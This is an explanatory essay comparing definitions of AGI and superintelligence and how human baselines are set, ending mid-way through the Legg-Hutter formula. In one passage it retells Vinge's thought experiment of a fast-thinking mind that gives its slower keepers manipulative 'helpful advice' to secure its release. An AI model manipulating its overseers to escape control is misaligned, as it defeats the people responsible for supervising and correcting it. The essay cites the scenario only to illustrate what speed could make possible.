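OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that "outperform humans" at most paid work. Morris and colleagues match this to Virtuoso, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but the charter doesn't specify which humans. An employer might replace a bookkeeper with any system better than the average bookkeeper, which would put the threshold at Competent. If "outperform humans" means outperforming all of them, the threshold is Superhuman.

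Morris and colleagues don't explain their choice, which fits poorly with another part of their paper. They expect serious job displacement at the Expert level, as machines become good enough to replace people in one industry after another. They may have placed the charter higher because of the word "autonomous". Their scheme separates autonomy from ability, but they think that AI will probably work well without supervision only at Virtuoso or above.

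Using paid work as the set of tasks has an advantage, because economies already put a price on it. Morris and colleagues see two drawbacks. First, some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional understanding and artistic creativity, have no clear price, though they may help someone run a company or write a book that sells. Second, a system produces economic value only when it is in use, so a law or a trade union could keep it from counting as an AGI by blocking its use. Morris and colleagues would rather ask whether a system could do the work than whether it does. The charter's wording allows that reading, since a system can outperform people in a trial without being deployed.

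"Most" is also unclear. It could refer to the number of occupations, the hours worked or the wages paid. Much economically valuable work is physical, but Morris and colleagues guess that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Prices also change. Work that machines do cheaply tends to lose its market value, and the work people still pay well for may be what machines can't do. A system could therefore take over more and more of today's jobs without ever doing most of the work that is valuable at the time.

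Profit would be an even worse measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and objects that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman repeated OpenAI's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define the term.

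### A well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. They choose the tasks using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which most major IQ tests now follow. Researchers developed the theory over about a century by giving people many mental tests and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

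Hendrycks and colleagues take ten domains from this theory, each worth 10 points out of 100, and divide each domain's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 earned 7 of these 10 points, losing 2 on induction and 1 on adapting to unstated rules. The AGI score is the sum over all ten domains, and only 100% counts as AGI.

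| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
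| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting the odd one out among pictures | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

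*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) gives GPT-5's total as 58%, a figure from an earlier version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. The one-point difference means very little, because people grade the answers by hand and Hendrycks and colleagues expect other graders to make their own estimates.

The choice of domains matters more. GPT-5 got 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which are largely what schools teach. It earned 28 of 70 points, or 40%, in the other seven domains. A list with one academic domain instead of three would have given the same model a lower score. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable.

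A well-educated adult would also be unlikely to score 100%. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many people with doctorates would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect score represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered every dimension tested, rather than a person with a college degree. The threshold therefore describes someone much rarer than the educated adult in the definition. Burnell and colleagues criticise this and other earlier attempts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The AGI score isn't a percentile, which would require a group of people to have taken the same test.

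An LLM that can't store new memories can still reread a very long transcript of earlier conversations, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these substitutes "capability contortions", and their score doesn't count them as long-term memory. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who only wants the work done may not care, as long as the workaround lasts for the whole job.

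"A Definition of AGI" recommends publishing a system's ten separate scores because the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Fourati objects more broadly that adding up the domain scores lets strengths hide gaps, and proposes averages that penalise uneven profiles.

### A representative sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues' framework, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework places knowledge of subjects such as history or medicine under memory instead of giving each subject its own faculty.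 It treats speed as something to measure across all the faculties, not as a separate ability, partly because speed depends on hardware.

The evaluation has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks are private, so that the system can't have met the answers in training, and an outside party audits them. They vary in format and in how hard people find them.
2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary schooling does the same tasks under the same conditions.
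3. Testers work out what share of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty, and report the ten results as a profile with an estimate of the uncertainty.

Burnell and colleagues chose adults with some schooling because they want to predict how systems will perform in real situations, which require knowledge people usually gain through education. This is a lower bar than Morris and colleagues' skilled adults, because when a task requires training, most of the sample will have had none.

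They never say what profile would make a system an AGI, but the median in all ten faculties looks like the minimum. They say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, and they describe any score below the sample's median as a significant weakness. They expect a system that reached the median in every faculty to do well in many real-world situations. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need "further scrutiny", because no practical sample captures everything that people can do.

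Reaching the median in all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Because of the g factor, the real proportion must be higher. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the proportion would be one in eleven. The other ten people would each fall below the median in at least one faculty, and nobody would say that they lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues' condition is reasonable for a machine that has to stand in for people in general, but a typical person wouldn't meet it.

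The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper belong to three hypothetical systems. They report large gaps in the existing tests and announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due in June 2026. Without good tests for half of the faculties, nobody can complete a reliable profile. *Gubernaut* (2026) later used the framework to evaluate a single component, a controller that regulates the simulated emotions of an LLM agent. It compares the agent with and without the controller and claims measured effects on two faculties. This provides evidence about the controller but doesn't test the framework, because it doesn't compare a whole system with a human sample.

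Burnell and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about tools. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose a system's parts and may not be able to separate them. They concede that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test of memory, since a system can search the internet for the date of a battle instead of recalling it. They therefore propose deciding about tools test by test, and giving the people in the sample the same tools.

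### One system and several verdicts

A hypothetical system could be at the 95th percentile of adults in seven of these faculties, the 60th in attention and social cognition, and the 10th in memory. It would reason, plan and solve problems better than 95% of adults but have a worse memory than 90% of them.

| Definition | Compared with whom | Which tasks, and how many | Is the system an AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
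| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | No particular group | A wide range, flaws allowed | Yes |
| Genewein and colleagues | The median adult | Most cognitive tasks | Yes, unless poor memory spoils most tasks |
| Morris and colleagues, at Competent | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks, share unstated | Unclear |
| OpenAI's charter | Unspecified humans | Most economically valuable work | Depends on how much work needs a good memory |
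| Legg's minimal AGI | A typical adult | Virtually everything people can typically do | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary schooling | Ten faculties, no significant weakness | No threshold, but memory rules out human generality |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten domains, full marks in all | No |
| Top human-Expert Dominating AI | The best professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No |

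Morris and colleagues' definition is the hardest to apply. The system's percentiles come from a sample of ordinary adults, so scoring above the median in nine of the ten faculties might not satisfy the definition's "most". The 60th percentile of ordinary adults in social cognition might be well below the median of people who counsel or negotiate for a living. If the two middling faculties fall short for this reason, only seven of the ten remain, and the system probably isn't Competent. Even the 95th percentile of ordinary adults might not be enough on specialist tasks, as the chess example suggests.

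A system that is weak in one faculty out of ten won't necessarily fail one task in ten. A bad memory would hardly affect the translation of a letter, but it could ruin a month-long project in which later steps depend on earlier decisions. If most paid work consists of such projects, a system with a bad memory fails OpenAI's definition even if its other faculties are excellent. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how weakness in a given faculty affects real work.

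Hendrycks and colleagues score systems in marks rather than percentiles, so the percentiles have to be converted. A generous examiner might give full marks for the nine faculties above the median and none for memory, for a total of 90%. That is still not AGI, and it is close to the case of amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. Averaging the percentiles instead gives 79.5. A harmonic mean, one of the stricter averages that Fourati considers, gives 48, because a single low number lowers it sharply.

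Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with a real claim that the generative AI systems of the time were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on human psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another assessor might score some of them differently. The claim compares AI with a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but only on "many" tasks, while their definition requires mastery of every domain.

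### Does "human level" refer to anything?

A sceptic can object that no choice of people would help, because there is no such thing as the human level. People differ enormously, and the same person does better after ten years of school or with a calculator. A machine could therefore be above or below human level depending on who it is compared with.

For existing benchmarks, there is strong evidence that "human level" depends on which people are tested. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI researchers for often comparing their systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or people found online. Reviews of these comparisons have found small samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no estimates of uncertainty. On a benchmark of doctoral-level science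 questions, experts in the field averaged about 70%, while leading models scored 85–88%. A random sample of adults would presumably have done much worse than the experts, so a model that scored 50% could have been far below or far above human level, depending on which group was used for comparison.

Romero and colleagues address this by using the whole world's population as the baseline. They take questions from international school tests and other large studies that report what share of test-takers answered correctly. They then describe those test-takers to an LLM and ask it to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, language, health and how much people forget after leaving school. A question has a higher level if fewer people would answer it correctly. If success becomes ten times rarer with each level, a question that one person in a hundred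 can answer is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers can't check their final estimates directly. They tested the method on smaller problems, using a subgroup's results to predict those of the whole group of test-takers, and the best versions had low errors. These results are encouraging, but going from the pupils in an international study to all living adults is a much bigger step. The world's population is also not always the right comparison, though it is less arbitrary than a class of graduate students. A hospital considering AI to read X-rays, for example, needs to know how the AI compares with radiologists.

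The better reply to the sceptic is that a comparison needs only a stated sample and stated conditions, not a universal human level. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and design experiments, reports both. Its human sample was 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. Each was paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with the same time, computing power and AI coding assistant as the systems, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The baseline is the best human attempt on each task. Because these conditions are public, readers can work out that a model that falls short of the baseline might still be better than the average expert.

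*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, requires any report that includes a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualified them and how the testers recruited them. Without these details, outsiders can't tell what "expert level" means.

A human baseline also needs to specify which tools people use. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. The useful test of whether it is safe enough is a comparison with a person driving a car that has modern safety features, because that is what it would replace. By the same reasoning, a fair baseline for an AI translator in 2026 is a human translator who uses AI. As people get better tools and more schooling, a system that stays the same will fall to a lower percentile of human performance, so a claim of human-level performance needs a date as well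 as a sample of people.

Specifying which people a system is compared with answers the objection that "human level" is meaningless, because anyone can then check whether the system outperformed 60% of that group. It doesn't settle which group to use. Romero and colleagues point out that units such as the metre also began as conventions, but the metre is useful because people agreed on one length. Morris, Hendrycks and Burnell and their respective colleagues have each chosen a different group.

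## How far above human level does superintelligence begin?

No agreed threshold separates superintelligence from human-level AI, and definitions differ over whom the machine has to outperform and by how much. The least demanding include a machine about as good as human experts in every field. The most demanding require it to outperform all human experts combined, or to be as far above the most capable person as that person is above a mouse. Most definitions express the margin with an adverb such as "far" or "greatly".

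Let B(n) be the best result that up to n well-coordinated people could achieve on some task. B(1) is the best individual's result, and B(n) never falls as n grows, because a bigger group can always leave the work to its best member. B(n) hardly rises for chess but rises steeply for designing an airliner, since nobody could design one alone. Some definitions set the threshold for ASI at B(1), others at B(n) for a whole research field, and the most demanding at B(n) for everyone alive.

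### Expert level in every field

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* gives one of the loosest definitions of ASI, as a system that surpasses "human beings in virtually all domains" and can potentially set its own goals. If "human beings" means typical adults, a machine slightly better than the median adult at everything would qualify, even though it would be worse at medicine than any doctor. Genewein and colleagues would call the same machine an AGI.

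A machine as good as human experts in every field is a more plausible candidate. Genewein and colleagues place it between their definitions of AGI and ASI, but say it is arguably a form of superintelligence. It wouldn't beat leading specialists in their own subjects, so it wouldn't be superhuman at any single task. But no person has that range, and many problems need several kinds of expertise at once. Planning a drug trial, for example, requires knowledge of pharmacology, statistics and law, and usually takes a team whose members only partly understand one another.

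The physicist Anthony Aguirre calls a very similar machine an AGI. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, he grades general-purpose AI in four steps. "Human-competitive" AI performs tasks as well as an average person. "Expert-competitive" AI does most tasks as well as an expert, but with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI does roughly all intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help, and learns new skills efficiently. Superintelligence exceeds full AGI. To convey what full AGI would be like, Aguirre asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of combined into one, who also speaks 100 languages and never tires. He admits that this is a very high threshold for AGI, because it describes the combined abilities of a large group of top experts. Aguirre therefore agrees with Genewein and colleagues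 that no human has this kind of intelligence, and disagrees with them only about whether to call it AGI.

### Better than any individual

404 Media's *Google DeepMind is hiring a post AGI research scientist* describes ASI as AI that is "smarter than the smartest human in all domains". This could mean outperforming the single smartest person in every domain, or outperforming the best person in each domain. The second is much harder, because the smartest person alive probably plays chess worse than the world champion and speaks worse Finnish than a Finnish child.

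Morris and colleagues' top level, Superhuman, requires a system to beat the best person at every task (B(1) on every task). In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++, which is far beyond that. AI+ is a lower bar than Superhuman. It concerns overall intelligence, so a machine that equalled the best specialist in every field would probably qualify. That machine would not be Superhuman, because it would not beat those specialists.

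No machine could outperform everyone at every task. Two competent adults always draw at noughts and crosses, so a machine can play faster but not better. That is a good reason for definitions to say "virtually all" tasks instead of "all".

### Far above any individual

The statistician Irving John Good set a wide margin in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his best-known conclusion, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", and his opinion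 that human survival depends on building one early.

Good's definition requires more than this argument needs, since a machine that was brilliant at designing machines but hopeless at history could still start an intelligence explosion. The definition may also set the bar for design ability too low. Thousands of people work on a modern chip or AI model, so a machine could surpass any single designer and still be less capable than the organisation that built it. Good's word "far" might cover that difference, but he doesn't specify how far a machine must surpass humans.

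Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition is probably the most widely quoted. *AI as IA* (2025) reports that he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in nearly every domain that people care about. Bostrom called the definition tentative, and it leaves open how the machine works and whether it is conscious. It is slightly less demanding than Good's. A machine that was bad at writing jokes but far better than people at everything else could meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's, which covers every intellectual activity. Good also specified the cleverest person, while Bostrom wrote only "humans", so it is unclear whether a machine that only matched the best surgeons would greatly exceed human performance at surgery.

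Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one area and are useless outside it. AlphaFold could be one. Genewein and colleagues exclude it from ASI because it isn't general. Bostrom's main definition excludes it too, so the difference is in vocabulary.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) replaces the adverb with a statistical test. At its top level, AAI-5, a machine has to beat teams of human experts, or the best existing automated systems, on every family of test tasks, with the same equipment and limits on cost. For each family, testers calculate

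m = average lead ÷ (standard deviation of the leads ÷ √number of tasks)

and the machine passes if m is at least some threshold, such as 2. Suppose a machine leads by an average of 1 point out of 100, and its leads have a standard deviation of 10 points. On 100 tasks, m is 1 and the machine fails. On 400 tasks, m is 2 and it passes, although it is no better than before. The test therefore shows that a lead is unlikely to be due to chance, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the lead is large. In that sense AAI-5 is less demanding than Good's definition.

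The other conditions for AAI-5 are stricter. The machine must keep improving itself at an accelerating rate and score close to the maximum on measures of coordination and embodiment. A machine that outperformed every team of experts but never changed its own design would not be superintelligent on this scale. The second-best machine in the world would not qualify either if the testers used the best one as their baseline.

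### Better than a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete description of the threshold. They describe an ASI as having superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. At a minimum, it reliably outperforms a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010.

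They chose these numbers to give readers a feel for the idea, and compare the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They don't need an exact threshold. They think of intelligence as a continuum, so for their purposes ASI only has to be well above AGI.

Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence above what a large group of people can do, not just above the best individual. A single AI system can run as millions of copies at once, as LLMs already do, so it is often unclear whether to count it as one individual or many. If the bar were the best individual, an AGI no cleverer than an ordinary person might become an ASI simply because its owner rented more computers to run more copies. People also already form groups that outperform any individual. Boeing can design an airliner, which no engineer could do alone, so if beating individuals were enough,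 a large company would be superintelligent.

Large groups do some tasks badly, such as writing a sonnet together. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare the ASI with the best that the group could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. Their bar is B(n) with n in the tens of thousands, and it can never be lower than B(1).

The human baseline keeps rising as people get better tools and education. In the extreme case, people could match any ASI by building their own and giving it the problem, so no machine could ever count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues therefore fix the group's technology at 2010 levels, because they believe that ten years from that date would not be enough for the group to build an ASI and then use it.

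The group could still build narrow AI despite the fixed date. Researchers who began the decade with the technology of 2010 had AlphaFold 2 by the end of 2020. If the problem were to predict the shapes of proteins, a well-coordinated group might build a similar system, and the ASI would have to beat it. But the fixed date gives the machine an advantage unrelated to intelligence. Biologists worked out how to edit genes with CRISPR in 2012. A machine that has read about CRISPR could beat the group at designing a gene therapy because the group would have to discover the technique first. The comparison is fairest for problems on which people have made little progress since 2010.

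**Human obsolescence.** Genewein and colleagues also mention defining ASI by "human obsolescence". On the plainest reading, ASI begins when people no longer have anything useful to add to cognitive work. This definition compares machines working alone with machines that have human help, so it doesn't need imaginary experts from 2010. But it could set a very different threshold. The threshold could be lower, because a machine that equalled the best specialists and cost less than their salaries might leave them with nothing to contribute, even if it couldn't outperform a research field. It could also be higher, since people might still be needed to tell a machine what they wanted after it had outperformed every research field.

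Genewein and colleagues concede that a benchmark comparing an AI system directly with a research field would be completely impractical, since it would take years and occupy enormous numbers of people. They add that someone who gave an ASI only mundane tasks would not recognise it as one. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes the study of AI beyond AGI as moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research, but the research-field definition is still closer to a thought experiment than to a test.

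Single problems are easier to judge. Genewein and colleagues note that by late 2026, AI had constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Mathematicians had worked on related questions for decades. Even if the proof exceeds what a field of experts could have done in ten years, it solves only one problem, and ASI would have to exceed such a field on virtually all problems. Demis Hassabis proposed testing whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. Genewein and colleagues present this as a possible test for ASI because it calls for a new way of thinking about physics. The test has a similar limitation, because an AI that passed it would have matched one extraordinary person.

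### Humanity as a whole, and the mouse

Aguirre defines superintelligence as AI that far surpasses human capabilities in all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise". Aguirre suggests imagining, as a bare minimum, a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. Dealing with them would be like negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

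On many single problems, Aguirre's bar is probably not much higher than Genewein and colleagues'. If 50,000 well-coordinated experts can't prove a theorem, adding the other eight billion people is unlikely to help. But humanity works on many problems at once, and a machine with enough computing power to outperform any one research field might not be able to outperform all of them in the same year. Aguirre also doesn't fix a date, so "collective human expertise" presumably includes whatever AI people have at the time, which means the bar rises as AI improves.

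Chalmers defines AI++ as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Like Good's definition, this compares the machine with one person, but it may be the highest bar of all. No number of mice working together could do algebra. If people stood in the same relation to AI++, all of humanity working together couldn't do some of the things it did. Whether anything could be that far above us depends on what distance in intelligence means. Chalmers offered the mouse as an illustration and gave no unit of measurement.

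### One system under each definition

A machine could be exactly as good as the best specialist in every field and think at human speed. Its owner could run a million copies, which could divide work among themselves.

| Definition | What the machine must do | One copy | A million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | Surpass human beings in virtually all domains | Yes, if that means people in general | Yes |
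| Genewein and colleagues' intermediate case | Match experts across a broad range of tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Chalmers's AI+ | Be more intelligent than the most intelligent person | Probably | Probably |
| Morris and colleagues' Superhuman level | Beat the best person at each task | No, it only ties | On tasks that the copies can share |
| Bostrom | Greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains | Depends on which humans | Yes, if nearly all tasks can be shared |
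| AAI-5 | Beat expert teams at equal cost, and improve itself ever faster | No | Unclear |
| Good | Far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | No | No, if any activity can't be shared |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | Beat what a research field could do in ten years | No | Unclear |
| Aguirre's superintelligence | Outperform collective human expertise | No | No |
| Chalmers's AI++ | Exceed the ablest person as that person exceeds a mouse | No | No |

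One copy is a full AGI by Aguirre's definition, provided it can also learn new skills and work without help. A million copies fall short of his definition of superintelligence because each only equals a top expert and runs at ordinary speed. The copies also wouldn't outnumber the world's several million researchers.

Dividing work among copies of a system matters most for the intermediate definitions. A million copies could check a legal archive far faster than any lawyer, but it is less obvious that they would write a better novel than the best novelist. They could write a million novels and keep the best one, if they could tell which it was. Producing many answers and selecting the best works well for mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, and less well where judging an answer is as hard as producing it.

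For Genewein and colleagues' ASI, suppose again that the human group numbers 50,000. The copies are 20 times as numerous, so if they can share all the work, they need half a year to do what the group does in ten. Now suppose that a fraction f of the ten years consists of steps that extra workers can't shorten. The copies then need

10 × (f + (1 − f) ÷ 20) years

which is less than ten years unless f is 1. If half of the ten years is unavoidable waiting, for crops to grow or patients to recover, the copies need five and a quarter years. Thinking faster would help with the rest of the work but not with the waiting, and even a much cleverer machine would have to wait unless it could find a way round the experiment. Given the same ten years as the group, the copies would still have time to spare on any problem that extra workers can speed up. On problems that can't be shared at all, the copies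 would only equal the best person in the group.

Genewein and colleagues are more confident about a different case, in which millions or billions of human-level AGIs each run orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this wouldn't be the step from AGI to ASI, even if no single copy were a genius. But elsewhere in the paper they leave open which problems such groups could solve better than their members, and whether copies of the same model would gain as much from cooperating as people with different skills do. This second position seems better supported, because the fact that many fast workers produce more work doesn't show that they could do virtually everything better than a research field.

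### Could AGI and ASI arrive together?

Current AI is much better at some tasks than others, so the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. Suppose an AI is scored on 100 tasks, where 50 matches the median adult and 100 matches the best person. It scores 130 on sixty tasks, 80 on thirty and 20 on the remaining ten, and every score rises by 10 points a year.

This AI is already an AGI under a definition like Genewein and colleagues', which requires the human median on most tasks. If AGI has to match people on every task, the AI will take three more years to qualify, when its ten weakest scores reach 50. Its other scores will then be 160 and 110, so it will be better than every person at ninety of the hundred tasks. It still won't be an ASI by Morris and colleagues' standard, because the ten weakest scores must first pass 100, which will take more than five years after that.

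A demanding definition of AGI therefore shortens the interval before ASI, in this example from eight years to five. Those five years are the time the machine's worst abilities take to improve from the level of the median adult to that of the best person. Being superhuman elsewhere doesn't shorten that time unless the machine can use its strengths to repair its weaknesses. It might be able to do so if AI research is among the ninety tasks, and the five years could then shrink to months. Genewein and colleagues consider such a feedback loop possible but say that nobody yet understands how it would behave, and that it might fizzle out.

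If groups of AGIs can outperform research fields, ASI could also follow AGI quickly just from running more copies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They also cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the number of AIs that can run at once might grow about 25-fold a year. Growing from one copy of an AGI to a million would take six years at the first rate and a little over four at the second. Both times are probably overestimates, because a company that could afford to train an AGI could run many copies from the start.

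Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI could arrive as societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model. A group could then match a person before any individual agent did. Whether the group was an AGI or already an ASI would depend on how many agents its owners could afford to add and how much each extra agent helped.

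## What would it mean to be many times more intelligent than a human?

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a machine "three orders of magnitude beyond human" would be a thousand times as intelligent as a person. A machine could think a thousand times as fast as a person, run as a thousand copies, use a thousand times as much computing power as an earlier model, or finish jobs that take people a thousand times as long. It is harder to define a thousand times as much intelligence, because intelligence has no accepted unit. The mathematical measure closest to providing one has a maximum score, which may be less than ten times the human score.

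Saying that one thing is several times greater than another requires a scale with a true zero. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) uses temperature to explain why. The step from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the step from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 200 kelvin is twice as hot as 100 kelvin. Running speed also has a true zero, and someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But if one pupil answers six questions out of ten correctly and another answers four, nobody would say that the first is 50% better at mathematics.

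Genewein and colleagues give one explicit multiple in their description of ASI, and it concerns speed. The system should outperform a research field and also take perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster (summarised in the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (quoted from the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*).

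Bostrom's example of the speed form is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage quoted by Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem to slow down accordingly. Bostrom imagines a mind at 10,000 times human speed watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. (From a height of one metre it would be about an hour and a quarter.)

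These multiples are meaningful as measures of how fast a mind works, but they don't measure how hard a problem it can solve. Genewein and colleagues note that LLMs can already take in several books in seconds. That is at least as fast as Bostrom's 10,000-fold emulation reads, but nobody concludes that LLMs are 10,000 times as intelligent as human readers. A company can also halve a model's response time by running it on more hardware, without making its answers more intelligent.

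Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called fast thinking "weak superhumanity", but it would be more powerful than the name suggests. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given a few years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. A year for the prisoner would last 32 seconds for the masters, so they would have a few minutes to notice what was going on.

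"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like, but offered an analogy: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, because a dog lacks abilities, such as the ability to do algebra, that no amount of extra speed would give it.

The analogy is less convincing as a prediction about people. A person with a thousand years could write things down, check them, invent instruments and build computers, none of which a dog can do. Bostrom allows for this by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on his book, the three forms differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the others.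 A fast enough human mind might therefore achieve quality superintelligence by designing it. Vinge made a similar allowance for a dog's mind that someone had cleverly rewired before speeding it up.

Having more minds is different from having a faster one. In an example from the reading-group notes, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. Groups also have to communicate, so the notes suggest that a single fast system could do anything a comparable group could do, at least as well. This may hold even though people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, because a fast system could try different approaches in turn.

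A commenter on the notes argues from the history of science that extra minds add almost nothing. The commenter estimates that the number of scientists grew 1,000 to 10,000 times between 1800 and 2000, while the number of significant advances on four lists stayed about the same. This is weak evidence, because people who compile such lists tend to pick the most prominent discoveries of each period, however many there were. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, blames the lack of growth on a shortage of easy problems. After publishing one simple experiment, this researcher could never do another as simple in the same subfield.

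Quality is the form people usually have in mind when they call a machine more intelligent, and it is the one that is hard to express as a multiple of human intelligence. Bostrom explains quality by comparing people with other animals, or with people who lack a particular mental ability. According to the reading-group notes, it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by a given factor. If a person can solve a hundred algebra problems and a dog can solve none, the ratio of their scores is a hundred divided by zero, which is undefined.

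### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter proposed a measure that would cover all three forms, since it depends only on what an agent achieves. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats every task as a repeated exchange in which the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one is the best strategy with fair coins, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

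The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where:

- π is the agent, expressed as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, expressed as a rule for the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
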